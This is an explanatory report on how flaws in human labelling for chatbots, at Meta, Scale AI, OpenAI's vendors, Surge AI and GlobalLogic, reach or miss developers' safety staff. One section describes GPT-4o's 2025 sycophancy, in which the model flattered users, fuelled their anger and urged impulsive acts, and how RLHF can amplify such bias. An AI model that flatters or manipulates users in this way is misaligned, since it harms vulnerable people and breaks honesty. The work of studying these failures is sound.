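*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that collected more than 80,000 ratings of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties. Labellers judged qualities such as fluency, tone and fit with local culture. Besides using a vendor's labellers, Meta directly hired an expert in each of 43 varieties. The experts commented on the guidelines and rated some of the same answers as the vendor's labellers.

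| Labellers | Regular contact | Other channels |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, internal | Calls and meetings as needed | Slack and email |
| IBM, external | Weekly meeting between researchers and the vendor's representative | Questions through the representative |
| Meta, image labels | Weekly meeting between researchers and the vendor | Shared question sheet and chat thread between researchers and the vendor |
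| Meta, language experts | Two or three live sessions a week | Escalation log; survey after each task |
| Meta, the vendor's language labellers | One session a week | Escalation log |

If sessions are evenly spaced, a question waits an average of three and a half days when they are held weekly and just over a day when they are held three times a week. The escalation log, a shared record of questions and doubtful cases, could shorten both waits, depending on how often the researchers read it.

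Meta's language experts could give the same kind of early warning as IBM's internal group, and their ratings could also reveal unreported faults. If all the vendor's labellers in one language misread a rule the same way, their ratings would differ from the expert's. But no language had more than one expert, so a difference may also mean that the expert misread the rule. Four of the 47 varieties had no expert.

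Meta's researchers found some of the first faults by doing the labelling themselves. In a pilot in five languages that they spoke, they could not agree reliably on how well answers suited the local culture. They rewrote the prompts and guidelines and built a new rating tool. In those languages, the share of paired ratings of cultural fit that were within one point of each other rose from 75 per cent in the pilot to 84 per cent in the final dataset, though in Italian it fell from 79 to 71 per cent. So much changed between the two rounds that the improvement can't be credited to communication.

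### Buyers with no line to labellers

Many buyers of data have had no such arrangements. Between December 2020 and July 2021, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 labellers in India, ten people who run or manage annotation projects and 12 practitioners who use the data for *Whose AI Dream?* (2022). Most of the labellers worked on images for self-driving cars. The three researchers worked at Google, and Sambasivan had also led the study of data cascades.

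These labellers took problems to colleagues, quality checkers and team leads, often in a group chat. Only problems that none of them could solve went to the client, and the answer came back through the same levels. This handles questions efficiently, but it also means the client doesn't hear about any defect that the vendor's staff can work around. One labeller described software that moved the boxes out of place shortly before it crashed. An automatic check could not catch the error, so quality checkers who knew about the crashes watched for it. As long as they caught every case, the client would have had no reason to suspect that its labels depended on them.

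Feedback from labellers rarely got through the chain. In one case, a client rejected a batch because the labellers had not separated dry grass from gravel at the roadside, although the original guideline had not asked them to. A labeller argued that the distinction was pointless where a fence stood in the way, since the car would never get that close. Either the labeller's superiors or the client dismissed this as laziness (the account is unclear on which). The labeller may have been wrong about what the model needed, but nobody seems to have checked with the engineers who would have known.

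The practitioners at companies buying the data had no way to contact labellers directly either, and they knew little about how annotation was done. Two of the 12 considered contact unnecessary, but more thought that knowing how people produced the data would improve its quality. Only one practitioner's company regularly told labellers how their work had improved the model.

These buyers lack a direct channel to labellers partly because they pay annotation firms, whose client managers handle both the labellers and the contact with them. On crowd-work platforms, the buyers might have had some contact with labellers, but they also had to manage them. One interviewee remarked that engineers were there to build models, not to manage crowd workers. A developer that wants a direct channel has to take back some of the work it has paid the vendor to do.

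### No route to safety staff

None of these studies describes a route from labellers to the developer's safety staff. At IBM and Meta, the channels end with the researchers building the dataset, and in the Indian study they end with the client's project staff and engineers. Better channels can shorten discovery and relay time, but escalation time remains unknown. Meta told labellers on the image project to flag harmful or offensive phrases, which is the closest any of these studies comes to a safety report, but the paper does not say who received the flags.

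An example from Meta's language project shows why the recipient matters. A user asks in Danish how to read tiny writing on their wrist during an exam. One chatbot answer, a refusal with an offer of help with studying, scores two out of five. The other, advice on placing the writing so that invigilators don't get suspicious, scores four.

The tone guidelines call for language that isn't preachy, so the labellers may have applied them correctly, and an expert comparing ratings would have found nothing to report. But Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge model on most of the dataset and used it to reward a small research model for its answers. It is unknown whether this pair was in the training portion. A safety employee would have wanted to see such ratings before anyone used them as a reward.

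## Scale AI's labelling work for Google

Unlike the labellers at IBM and Meta, many of those on a project that the San Francisco company Scale AI ran for Google in 2023 and 2024 were apparently not trying to do the task. Some of Scale's staff noticed at the time. The public found out in June 2025, when the business magazine Inc. published an investigation by Blum, *Scale AI's efforts to train Google's Gemini were flooded with "spammy behavior"*, based on Scale's internal documents and the accounts of former workers. There is no public record of whether or when Google found out.

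### What Google was buying

According to Google, reviewers examined flagged answers from Bard, the chatbot since renamed Gemini, evaluators wrote better ones in line with Google's policies, and the company fine-tuned Bard on these. If Scale's labellers were among the evaluators, a bad answer from one of them could become an example for Bard to imitate.

Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework* cites documents that Business Insider obtained. They reportedly show that Scale's contractors generated thousands of answers with ChatGPT, compared them with Bard's and used them to bring Bard's up to the same standard. An answer that clearly beat ChatGPT's could earn a 15 per cent bonus. Scale denied using ChatGPT's answers to train any model and called the work standard side-by-side evaluation. The difference between training and evaluation matters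 because OpenAI's terms forbid developers to train rival models on its output. A labeller who secretly pasted in ChatGPT's text could therefore cause Google legal trouble as well as spoil the data.

The "Bulba Experts" programme was meant for specialists working in their own fields, and its tasks often called for an advanced degree. It is unclear whether the bonus applied to this programme.

Google was Scale's largest customer and planned to pay it up to $200 million in 2025. Scale's revenue in 2024 was $870 million, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), so the planned payment was up to about 23 per cent of that year's revenue. Silva found a similar dependence on single clients at other vendors.

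### Spam in the expert programme

The documents cover March 2023 to April 2024. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore's account of Blum's findings, gives this period as 11 months, but the dates are more than a year apart. Scale's staff used "spam" to mean "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

Some of these faults are harder to find than others. Any reviewer can spot gibberish, but only someone who knows the subject can spot a wrong step in a chemistry problem, and chatbot text may contain no errors at all. A combined count of "spam" would be of little use in estimating how many of the harder-to-find faults reviewers missed.

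Many of the spammers, who were freelancers on Scale-owned platforms such as Remotasks and Outlier, were paid. Former contractors told Inc. that catching them all became almost impossible. "People made so much money," said one, who added that Scale had hired "everybody who could breathe". A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved the work, said that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also recalled that Scale's allocations team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task.

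Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos and guidelines, it told staff to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This shut out careful workers along with careless ones, and some of those removed came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Scale also advised supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a program that guesses whether a chatbot wrote a text.

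A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed Scale had clear safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

### What would decide between the accounts

The former workers and Scale could both be right, because the workers described what labellers submitted and Scale's reply concerned what it delivered. For example, if 30 of every 100 submissions were spam and the safeguards caught 27 of them, about 4 per cent of the delivered work would still be spam. If the safeguards caught only 15, about 18 per cent would be. No such numbers are public for Bulba Experts.

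| What one would have to know | What is public | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of submissions that were spam | Former workers' recollections, without totals | Scale |
| Share of the spam that Scale removed | A general statement about safeguards | Scale |
| Share of spam in the delivered work | Nothing | Google, by having specialists check a random sample |
| When Google's data staff learned of the problem | Nothing | Either company, from messages and quality reports |
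| When Google's safety staff learned of it | Nothing | Google |

Landymore speculates that the spam might explain the well-known errors in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but there is no evidence that any of the labelling work went into that product.

Reviewers were catching spam and managers were writing memos about it while the programme ran, so the discovery time for much of the spam was probably short. Inc. published its report at least 14 months after the end of the period covered by the documents. That gap shows how long the public waited, but not the relay time. Scale may have told Google within days, Google's staff may have found bad answers in the first delivery and complained, or Google may have learned the extent of the problem from Inc.

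### Why a vendor may keep quiet

A vendor that sells by volume and checks its own work loses money when it finds defects. A hypothetical vendor charges $60 for an expert answer and pays the labeller $25. After paying for 10,000 answers, it discovers that 1,000 are spam. Replacing them would cost another $25,000 plus the reviewers' time, while delivering them would cost nothing unless the customer noticed. Reporting them could lead the customer to reject the whole batch, worth $600,000, and to ask about earlier ones.

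The cheapest honest option for a vendor is to replace the spam without telling the customer, which is roughly what Scale says it did. If the vendor's checks caught all the spam, it wouldn't harm the customer's model. But a customer that isn't told doesn't know that many of the people working on its project are cheating, so it has no reason to look harder for spam the vendor missed.

Scale's standard terms did little to change this. Google probably negotiated its own contract, in which case the standard terms did not apply to it, but they show what Scale offered everyone else. Under Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024), the company supplies its output "as is" and does not guarantee its accuracy. It does not normally refund fees, and customers have 60 days from the payment date to dispute them. Scale promises to notify customers if it makes a service materially worse, and it asks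 them to raise any concerns immediately. No clause requires it to tell customers about defects it finds in its own work.

For on-demand labelling, Scale AI's *[Legacy] Scale Product Terms* (2023) went further, stating that Scale "cannot control the quality of Output". That wording was in force for most of the Bulba period, until the end of February 2024, though nothing suggests that Google bought the expert programme as on-demand labelling. Scale AI's *Scale Product Terms* (2025) no longer contain it.

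Because refunds are rare under these terms, admitting to spam would cost Scale little on the current invoice, but it could lose Scale the next order. Scale AI makes the opposite case on its careers page, arguing that reliable quality makes "deals get bigger". That is plausible for defects that a customer can see, but a developer that buys expert answers because its own staff cannot write them will see fewer defects. The standard terms also forbid customers from using the service to benchmark Scale, which makes it harder to compare its work with a competitor's.

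### Borrowed accounts

Checking a labeller's degree or country is of little use if someone else does the work. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy organisation, sent reporters undercover into Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Spain or Canada earns far more than one in Kenya or India. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that some people buy a higher-paying account outright, while others work on someone else's account and split the pay.

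One reporter posed as a Spanish resident. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for the reporter's personal details and used them to start opening an Outlier account. He connected through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from a private home and is harder to detect than an ordinary VPN. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document. The man claimed to get ten such accounts ready for work every day.

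When the reporter tried to buy an account, another seller took $70, then $30 for extra software, and then demanded $50 more without handing anything over. In a second experiment, a reporter offered workers 40 per cent of an account's earnings. Six people from Kenya responded. One already had an arrangement with a Canadian owner who paid 50 per cent, and another showed proof of having worked through an Italian account.

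These conversations are good evidence that the market exists, but not of its size. Some of the sellers were swindlers, and the reporters never obtained a working account or connected any of the accounts with Bulba Experts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and closes them where necessary. One Kenyan who ran a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so the checks do catch some of the trade.

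Hidden workers can still do good work. The man with the Canadian arrangement said that accounts got suspended because of poor submissions, so he had a reason to be careful. The harm to defect reporting is more certain. A worker on a borrowed account who asks about a faulty instruction risks drawing attention. If several people share an account, its quality score averages their work, and a reviewer who finds one person's mistakes cannot tell which other answers that person wrote. The account's owner also becomes another intermediary, unknown to both the vendor and the developer.

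### Project files open to anyone

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had been running projects for Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI through public Google Docs. Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that the outlet reviewed 85 documents totalling thousands of pages. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google. They described specific weaknesses of Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and explained how contractors should deal with them.

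Other files listed thousands of contractors with their private email addresses and labels such as "high quality" or "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks" and another "move all cheating taskers". Some of Scale's suspicions were wrong, because the files also included people whom it had "mistakenly banned". A count of cheats based on these files may therefore include innocent contractors, and it would miss any cheats whom nobody suspected.

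Anyone with the link, in principle including Google's staff, could open the files. It is not known whether anyone at Google had links to the lists of cheats. Google declined to comment to Business Insider.

Some of the documents could also be edited. A stranger or a disgruntled contractor could have changed an instruction, and labellers who followed it would have produced defective data. No report suggests this happened. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from publicly sharing documents from its systems.

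### Meta's stake in Scale

That same month, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI unit. Meta's competitors now had a supplier that Meta nearly half owned. *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) quotes Garrett Lord, head of the competing vendor Handshake, as saying that AI companies did not want one another to find out what data they used. Lord had an interest in saying so, since demand for Handshake's services had "tripled overnight". Scale replied that its protection of customer data had not changed and that smaller competitors were spreading false claims.

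Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that OpenAI cut ties within days of Scale's deal with Meta. According to Ticong, OpenAI had already been reducing its orders for months, so the deal cannot be the whole explanation. Reuters reported that Google was planning to leave too. Press reports attributed the departures after the deal to confidentiality concerns. None of these customers publicly blamed the quality of the data, and Google did not publicly complain about the Bulba work.

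About two months after Meta's deal with Scale, TechCrunch reported that Meta's researchers considered Scale's data poor and preferred to work with its competitors Surge and Mercor. casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* treats this as proof that Scale had deceived its investors about its experts and compares the deal to a Ponzi scheme, which goes well beyond what TechCrunch reported. A Meta spokesperson denied any quality problems, according to the news summary *Meta $14.3B Scale AI Investment Faces Leadership Departures, Data Quality Concerns*.

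The denial is hard to interpret because Meta is both a customer and an owner. A customer has good reason to complain about bad data, but a public complaint would lower the value of Meta's own investment.

If Meta's part-ownership of Scale had improved defect reporting, one would expect accounts of Scale warning Meta's researchers about defects, but no report describes this. In TechCrunch's account, the researchers judged the data themselves after receiving it. Scale remained a separate company, and nothing suggests that labellers on Outlier gained a direct channel to Meta's researchers. There were still reasons to expect part-ownership to help. A vendor has less reason to fear losing a customer that would share the resulting loss. Wang also brought about ten Scale employees to Meta, according to Forbes, and they presumably knew the data's weak points and whom to ask about them.

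The deal probably made matters worse for Scale's other customers. To report a defect usefully, a developer has to explain what the data is for and where the model goes wrong, and it will hesitate to tell that to a company in which a competitor holds a 49 per cent stake.

Scale has since put more of its money into building AI applications for large companies and governments. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that in December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves AI developers, though Scale says it is still investing in that business. By June 2026 Meta had drafted some of its own engineers to label data, and many in its 6,500-person Applied AI unit were furious about the reorganisation, according to Stan (2026) in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*. Relay time is zero for any defect these engineers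 notice, but those who resent the work may not look carefully.

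## OpenAI contractors who used AI to do their ratings

Chatbot text was one of several kinds of spam in Scale's work for Google. According to one contractor, using AI was the surest way to lose the job on OpenAI's projects in 2026. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published two reports on these projects by Joseph Cox, both based on internal documents and interviews. They describe in unusual detail how reviewers look for labellers who let AI do their work. It is much harder to find out what happens to the ratings those labellers have already submitted.

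### The projects

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) described hundreds of contractors who read real conversations with ChatGPT and rate its replies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor notes what the user was trying to do, criticises several versions of the reply and rates them from one to seven. The aim is restrained, professional language, with less flattery, fewer emojis and less "AI-speak". One contractor said that the work paid more than $50 an hour but was repetitive, and that the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted one another. The supplier Mercor handles the contractors' pay.

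Eight days later, Cox (2026) published *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, based on other documents and on interviews with three contractors from various OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three worked for Mercor. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". One admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. It is unclear whether any of the people dismissed had worked on Project Lily.

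Mercor told Cox that it hires experts for their judgement, that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. When it confirms that someone has used AI for a task, it said, "we immediately remove them from the project". OpenAI declined to comment, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

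"Tons" in a group of thousands could mean one person in a hundred or one in five, and it includes only those whom reviewers caught.

### Why ratings of flattery matter for safety

Project Lily's contractors mark down flattery along with emojis. Flattery can be a safety problem, though they might reasonably take it, like emojis, for a matter of style. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI linked to mental health risks. Cox notes that several lawsuits allege the model's sycophancy contributed to suicides.

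OpenAI scores answers in training with several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It does not explain what makes up the main signal. If paid ratings are part of it, contractors help restrain the model when they mark flattery down, and careless rating weakens that restraint.

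Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on preference ratings, can also magnify a bias in those ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how the bias passes into the reward model, and how further training then amplifies it in the chatbot.

Human ratings do not always favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of preference data and finds that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where it was right to agree with the user. The pressure towards agreement varied with the subject and with how the annotation was organised, so an average can hide pressure on a single subject, as in the earlier example of the heart medicine.

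Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the updated model was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April, saw by the 27th that its behaviour was not as intended, and began withdrawing it on the 28th. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required before release tracked sycophancy.

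The testers in this case worked for OpenAI, so their doubts reached the company without delay. The people who decided on the release knew about those doubts but gave more weight to the favourable figures. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. Contractors' ratings of flattery therefore now affect decisions about whether to release a model, though the contractors may not know this.

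### What faulty ratings do to the reward

The best-known measurements of how many labellers use AI are old. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimates that workers on Mechanical Turk used AI for 33 to 46 per cent of their summaries of medical abstracts. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) put the share at around 30 per cent on another platform, Prolific. In their second experiment, with 720 workers, AI use fell from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent when they asked workers directly not to use it and showed the text as an image, which made it harder to copy.

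Neither figure can be applied to OpenAI's projects. A contractor paid $50 an hour has more to lose if caught using AI, but chatbots are also far better at the work than they were in 2023.

The summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues classified as AI-written kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones (40 per cent compared with 31), but they were also much more alike. That may be acceptable to a buyer who only wants a good summary. But a contractor who asks ChatGPT which reply is better submits the model's choice as a human rating.

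AI influences even labellers who make the final decision themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 labellers on subjective tasks. Those who saw a model's suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to test models, some scores rose by up to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings made with AI help could therefore make a chatbot look better in a test than people would find it.

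The effect on training depends on what the labeller does instead of rating properly. Suppose careful labellers prefer an honest reply to a flattering one 80 per cent of the time. Under the usual formula for reward models, the honest reply then scores ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, points higher. The table shows what happens when labellers who don't rate properly supply 30 per cent of the ratings. The third row uses an invented figure for how often the chatbot prefers the flattering reply.

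| Source of 30 per cent of the ratings | Recorded preference for the honest reply | Its lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Careful labellers, like the rest | 80% | 1.39 |
| People who choose at random | 71% | 0.90 |
| People who copy a chatbot that picks the flattering reply 70 per cent of the time | 65% | 0.62 |
| People who always do the opposite of a careful labeller | 62% | 0.49 |

The honest reply still leads in every row, but by a smaller margin, so any other reward signal that favours flattery, such as users' thumbs-up clicks, has more influence on the model.

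A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst reply. They had felt guilty about the work and wanted to sabotage the training. It is unclear whether OpenAI was among the companies. The contractor was not sure how much difference this made, since hundreds of other people were rating too, but International Business Times quotes them as saying "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

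The contractor's doubt is justified in a large pool. If one labeller in 100 always does the opposite of the others, the lead in the example falls only from 1.39 to 1.35. But a specialised subject may have only five qualified labellers, and if one of them is a saboteur, the lead falls to 0.75, just over half what it should be. Sabotage also leaves no chatbot text for a reviewer to notice. Reviewers could detect it only if other people rated the same replies, and even then they might mistake it for a difference in taste.

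### How reviewers look for AI use

The reviewers on OpenAI's projects are also contractors. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, such as frequent em dashes, and very fast work. They often post examples in Slack channels and ask whether the text is AI. One contractor said the answer was usually yes, but this shows only that colleagues shared the suspicion, since nobody in the channel could check how the text was written.

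The guidelines forbid reviewers to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because such tools "are not reliable", whereas Scale had advised its supervisors to use one. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects also must not use AI themselves, even to correct or translate their comments. Mercor's remark about investing in tools suggests that it may still run its own automatic checks.

A more reliable detector would not solve the problem, because it looks for patterns in wording and a score from one to seven contains no words. Contractors on Project Lily also write summaries and critiques, which reviewers can read. But a contractor could ask a chatbot for the scores and then write the critique by hand.

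Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested a method for detecting scores copied from a chatbot that needs no written text. The buyer has a chatbot answer the same questions as the labellers and groups the questions by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, the method measures how often a labeller agrees with a colleague on the same question, then subtracts how often their answers match on different questions. Careful labellers notice things that the chatbot missed, so they agree more often on the same question than on different ones. A labeller who copies the chatbot gives much the same answer throughout the group, so the difference is close to zero.

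The researchers tried this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, after replacing some of the labellers with simulated cheats. On average, a randomly chosen real labeller scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 70 per cent under older methods. Some real labellers still scored below the average cheat. People who form their own view and then blend it with the chatbot's would be harder to catch than the simulated cheats, who only copied or guessed. The method also requires a buyer to pay several people to rate the same answers.

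### Accusations without reasons

When most contractors are honest, even a fairly accurate check produces many false accusations. Suppose 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI to do their ratings. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of them but wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the others, they accuse 400 people correctly and 475 wrongly.

The guidelines tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, which should reduce such mistakes. They also say, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI," on the grounds that people who know the signs can hide them more easily.

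These signs are easy to hide, since anyone can delete em dashes or wait ten minutes before submitting a task. A vendor also can't rely on workers to confess. Veselovsky and colleagues identified 31 workers from strong evidence, such as pasted remnants of ChatGPT's web page or an impossibly short working time, and only 11 admitted using AI. The researchers also warn that strict measures can remove useful evidence. For example, a platform that blocks copying and pasting can no longer use pasting as a sign.

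But a labeller who doesn't know the reason for a suspicion can't respond to it. They may work fast because they are experienced, or have always used a lot of dashes. Scale's files did list workers it had "mistakenly banned". A labeller who ran a critique through Grammarly may not realise that this counts as using AI, and would learn nothing from an unexplained warning.

The rule can also hide other defects. Suppose two guidelines contradict each other and a labeller asks a chatbot which one to follow. The reviewer notices the chatbot's wording and reports the labeller, but nobody asks about the guidelines, so the contradiction remains for everyone else on the project. There is no public evidence that this has happened at OpenAI's vendors. The dismissed contractor who spoke to Cox gave a different explanation, saying they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

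A vendor could give accused contractors a hearing without revealing which signs of AI use it looks for. On a short call, a reviewer could open one of the suspect tasks and ask, without mentioning punctuation, why one reply got a six and another a three. Someone who had read the replies should be able to explain. Ten-minute calls with all 875 people accused in the example would take about 146 hours, which is not much for a project with 10,000 contractors. Cox's report mentions no hearing or appeal. It lists several of the signs, so keeping them secret now protects vendors less than it did.

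### How much gets past an audit

Reviewers can check only part of the work, so a labeller who uses AI may go unnoticed for a long time. Let p be the share of the person's tasks that are faulty, a the share that reviewers audit, and d the probability that a reviewer recognises a fault. The chance that any given task leads to a catch is then p·a·d, and the expected number of tasks up to the first catch is

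1/(p·a·d)

If 30 per cent of a contractor's tasks are faulty, and reviewers audit 5 per cent of tasks and recognise half the faults in those, the contractor would complete an average of 1/(0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5), or about 133 tasks, by the time they are caught. Around 40 of these would be faulty. At 15 minutes each, the tasks would take 33 hours, nearly a full working week. One contractor in 20 would complete 400 tasks without being caught.

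The formula assumes that reviewers choose tasks at random and that the labeller's habits stay the same. Reviewers who become suspicious will probably check more of a person's work, which shortens the wait. But reviewers who want to see a pattern must wait for more than one fault, and if they need three, the average wait rises to 400 tasks, about 120 of them faulty. Doubling d helps as much as doubling a, so teaching reviewers to recognise faults may be cheaper than hiring more of them.

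A developer that receives a finished batch has to decide whether to accept the whole delivery. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend acceptance sampling, which the US military first used for equipment it had bought. An inspector checks a random sample and rejects the batch if the sample contains more than a set number of faults. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad batch, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one.

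This example treats a batch with 5 per cent faulty ratings as bad and one with 1 per cent as tolerable. The risks below assume that the batch is large, the sample is random and the inspector recognises every fault.

| Ratings checked | Faults allowed | Chance of accepting a batch with 5% faulty | Chance of rejecting a batch with 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 36% | 18% |
| 50 | 0 | 8% | 39% |
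| 132 | 3 | 10% | 4% |

A 20-item check has a 36 per cent chance (0.95^20) of finding no faults in the bad batch. Checking 50 items with no faults allowed is much safer for the buyer, but it rejects many tolerable batches, which gives the vendor a reason to argue over every fault. Checking 132 items and allowing three faults keeps both risks fairly low.

AI-made ratings are hard to recognise, so it is optimistic to assume the inspector catches them all. If the inspector spots only half, the bad batch passes the 20-item check 60 per cent of the time and the 50-item check 28 per cent.

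Klie and colleagues report that many annotation projects use small samples without justifying their size. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, an estimate from a sample of 100 can easily be off by four percentage points in either direction. They found that inspectors can often save work by checking items one at a time and stopping once the result is clear. In simulations on a dataset with 6.4 per cent errors, this took about 92 checks on average under their stricter settings, compared with 585 for a single fixed sample.

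Klie and colleagues caution that their methods assume independent errors. AI use breaks this assumption because the faults cluster among the labellers who use it. Suppose one labeller in 20 uses AI for every rating and the others never use it, so that 5 per cent of the batch is faulty. A reviewer who checks 20 ratings drawn at random from the whole batch will miss the problem 36 per cent of the time, as before. But a reviewer who picks two labellers at random and checks ten ratings from each will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. Spreading the same number of checks over more labellers therefore makes the problem much more likely to be found.

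### After someone is removed

Clustering can also help, because one detected fault gives reviewers a reason to check the rest of that person's work. In the first example, reviewers catch the labeller after about 133 tasks. Removing the labeller prevents further faults but leaves about 39 faulty ratings in the data unless someone looks for them. Rechecking all 133 tasks would find many of these, but a reviewer who recognises only half the faults would still miss about 20, so having someone else redo the tasks would be safer.

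Cox's reporting doesn't show whether vendors do either. Mercor's statement covers removing people and does not mention their earlier ratings. It is also unknown whether OpenAI receives a list of the affected tasks, whether it removes them from the training data, or what it does if a model has already trained on them.

The relay time is also unknown. By 22 September 2026 at the latest, OpenAI knew that people had lost their jobs for using AI, since it declined to comment on the matter. If OpenAI helped to write the reviewers' guidelines, it had known for longer that some contractors used AI, though not necessarily whose ratings were affected. No source mentions a notice to its safety staff. They would have particular reason to want one if the removed contractor had been rating flattery, and a vendor could provide it with little effort by attaching the contractor's task numbers to the record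 of the removal.

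## Labelling instructions at Surge AI and GlobalLogic

The OpenAI contractors who left their ratings to a chatbot were breaking the rules, but labellers can also produce flawed data by following rules that are wrong. This may have happened on projects for Anthropic and Google. Surge AI reportedly wrote an instruction that Anthropic had never seen. At GlobalLogic, Google itself changed an instruction, and at least one rater thought the change was a mistake.

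### A list of websites for work on Claude

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on a Surge AI spreadsheet that listed which websites the company's gig workers could and could not use as they helped fine-tune Anthropic's chatbot Claude. *Here’s the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic’s AI* (Price, 2025) describes more than 120 permitted sites, including those of Harvard and nine other American universities, the New England Journal of Medicine and Bloomberg. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* puts the number of barred sites at more than 50. These included The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Reddit and Stanford University.

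Nobody has publicly explained the choice. Tom's Guide suspects concerns about copyright and notes that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over its use of data. But the list would be a poor way to keep Anthropic out of copyright disputes, because many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content. Three of them, the Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar, told Business Insider that they had no agreement letting Anthropic train on their data. Surge may instead have wanted workers to use reliable sources. That would fit the permitted sites, though the ban on Stanford would be odd.

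Whether the list was a defect therefore depends on its purpose, which outsiders don't know. Even a reasonable list could have skewed the data. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the instructions for 14 language datasets and found that, on average, 72.7 per cent of the examples in the instructions shared a single word pattern, which labellers could easily pick up and repeat. A list of approved sources might have a similar effect. Answers would cite Bloomberg but never The Wall Street Journal, and reviewers wouldn't count that as a fault.

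The spreadsheet was on Google Drive with other material about Surge's work for Anthropic, and anyone with the link could open it. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the vendor had created the document "without our involvement" and that "we were unaware of its existence until today". Surge declined to comment on who had made it, but said that it took data security seriously and restricted documents "by project and access level where possible". Surge locked the files shortly after Business Insider contacted it.

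By its own account, then, Anthropic learned of the list from a journalist. Surge's security settings did not prevent Anthropic's staff from seeing the file, since they could have opened it if someone had sent them the link. Nobody has published the date when Surge began using the list, so the length of the delay is unknown. Whether any of Surge's workers or managers saw a problem with the list is also unclear. If none did, almost all the delay was discovery time, and relay time was only as long as Business Insider took to ask Anthropic about it. No public record shows whether Anthropic's safety staff heard about the list.

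Surge also wrote "safety guidelines" on more dangerous subjects. According to Futurism, the magazine Inc. uncovered a set last updated in July 2024, under which a chatbot should refuse to explain how to break into an office building but may give a "general, high-level explanation of avoiding security". Surge replied that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. If labellers applied such rules without the developer's knowledge, Surge would be deciding which requests the model refuses, though there is no evidence that this happened with Claude.

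### Gemini raters who could no longer skip

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company, supplies raters who judge Gemini's answers. It used to instruct them to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that the guidelines now read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters instead had to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject.

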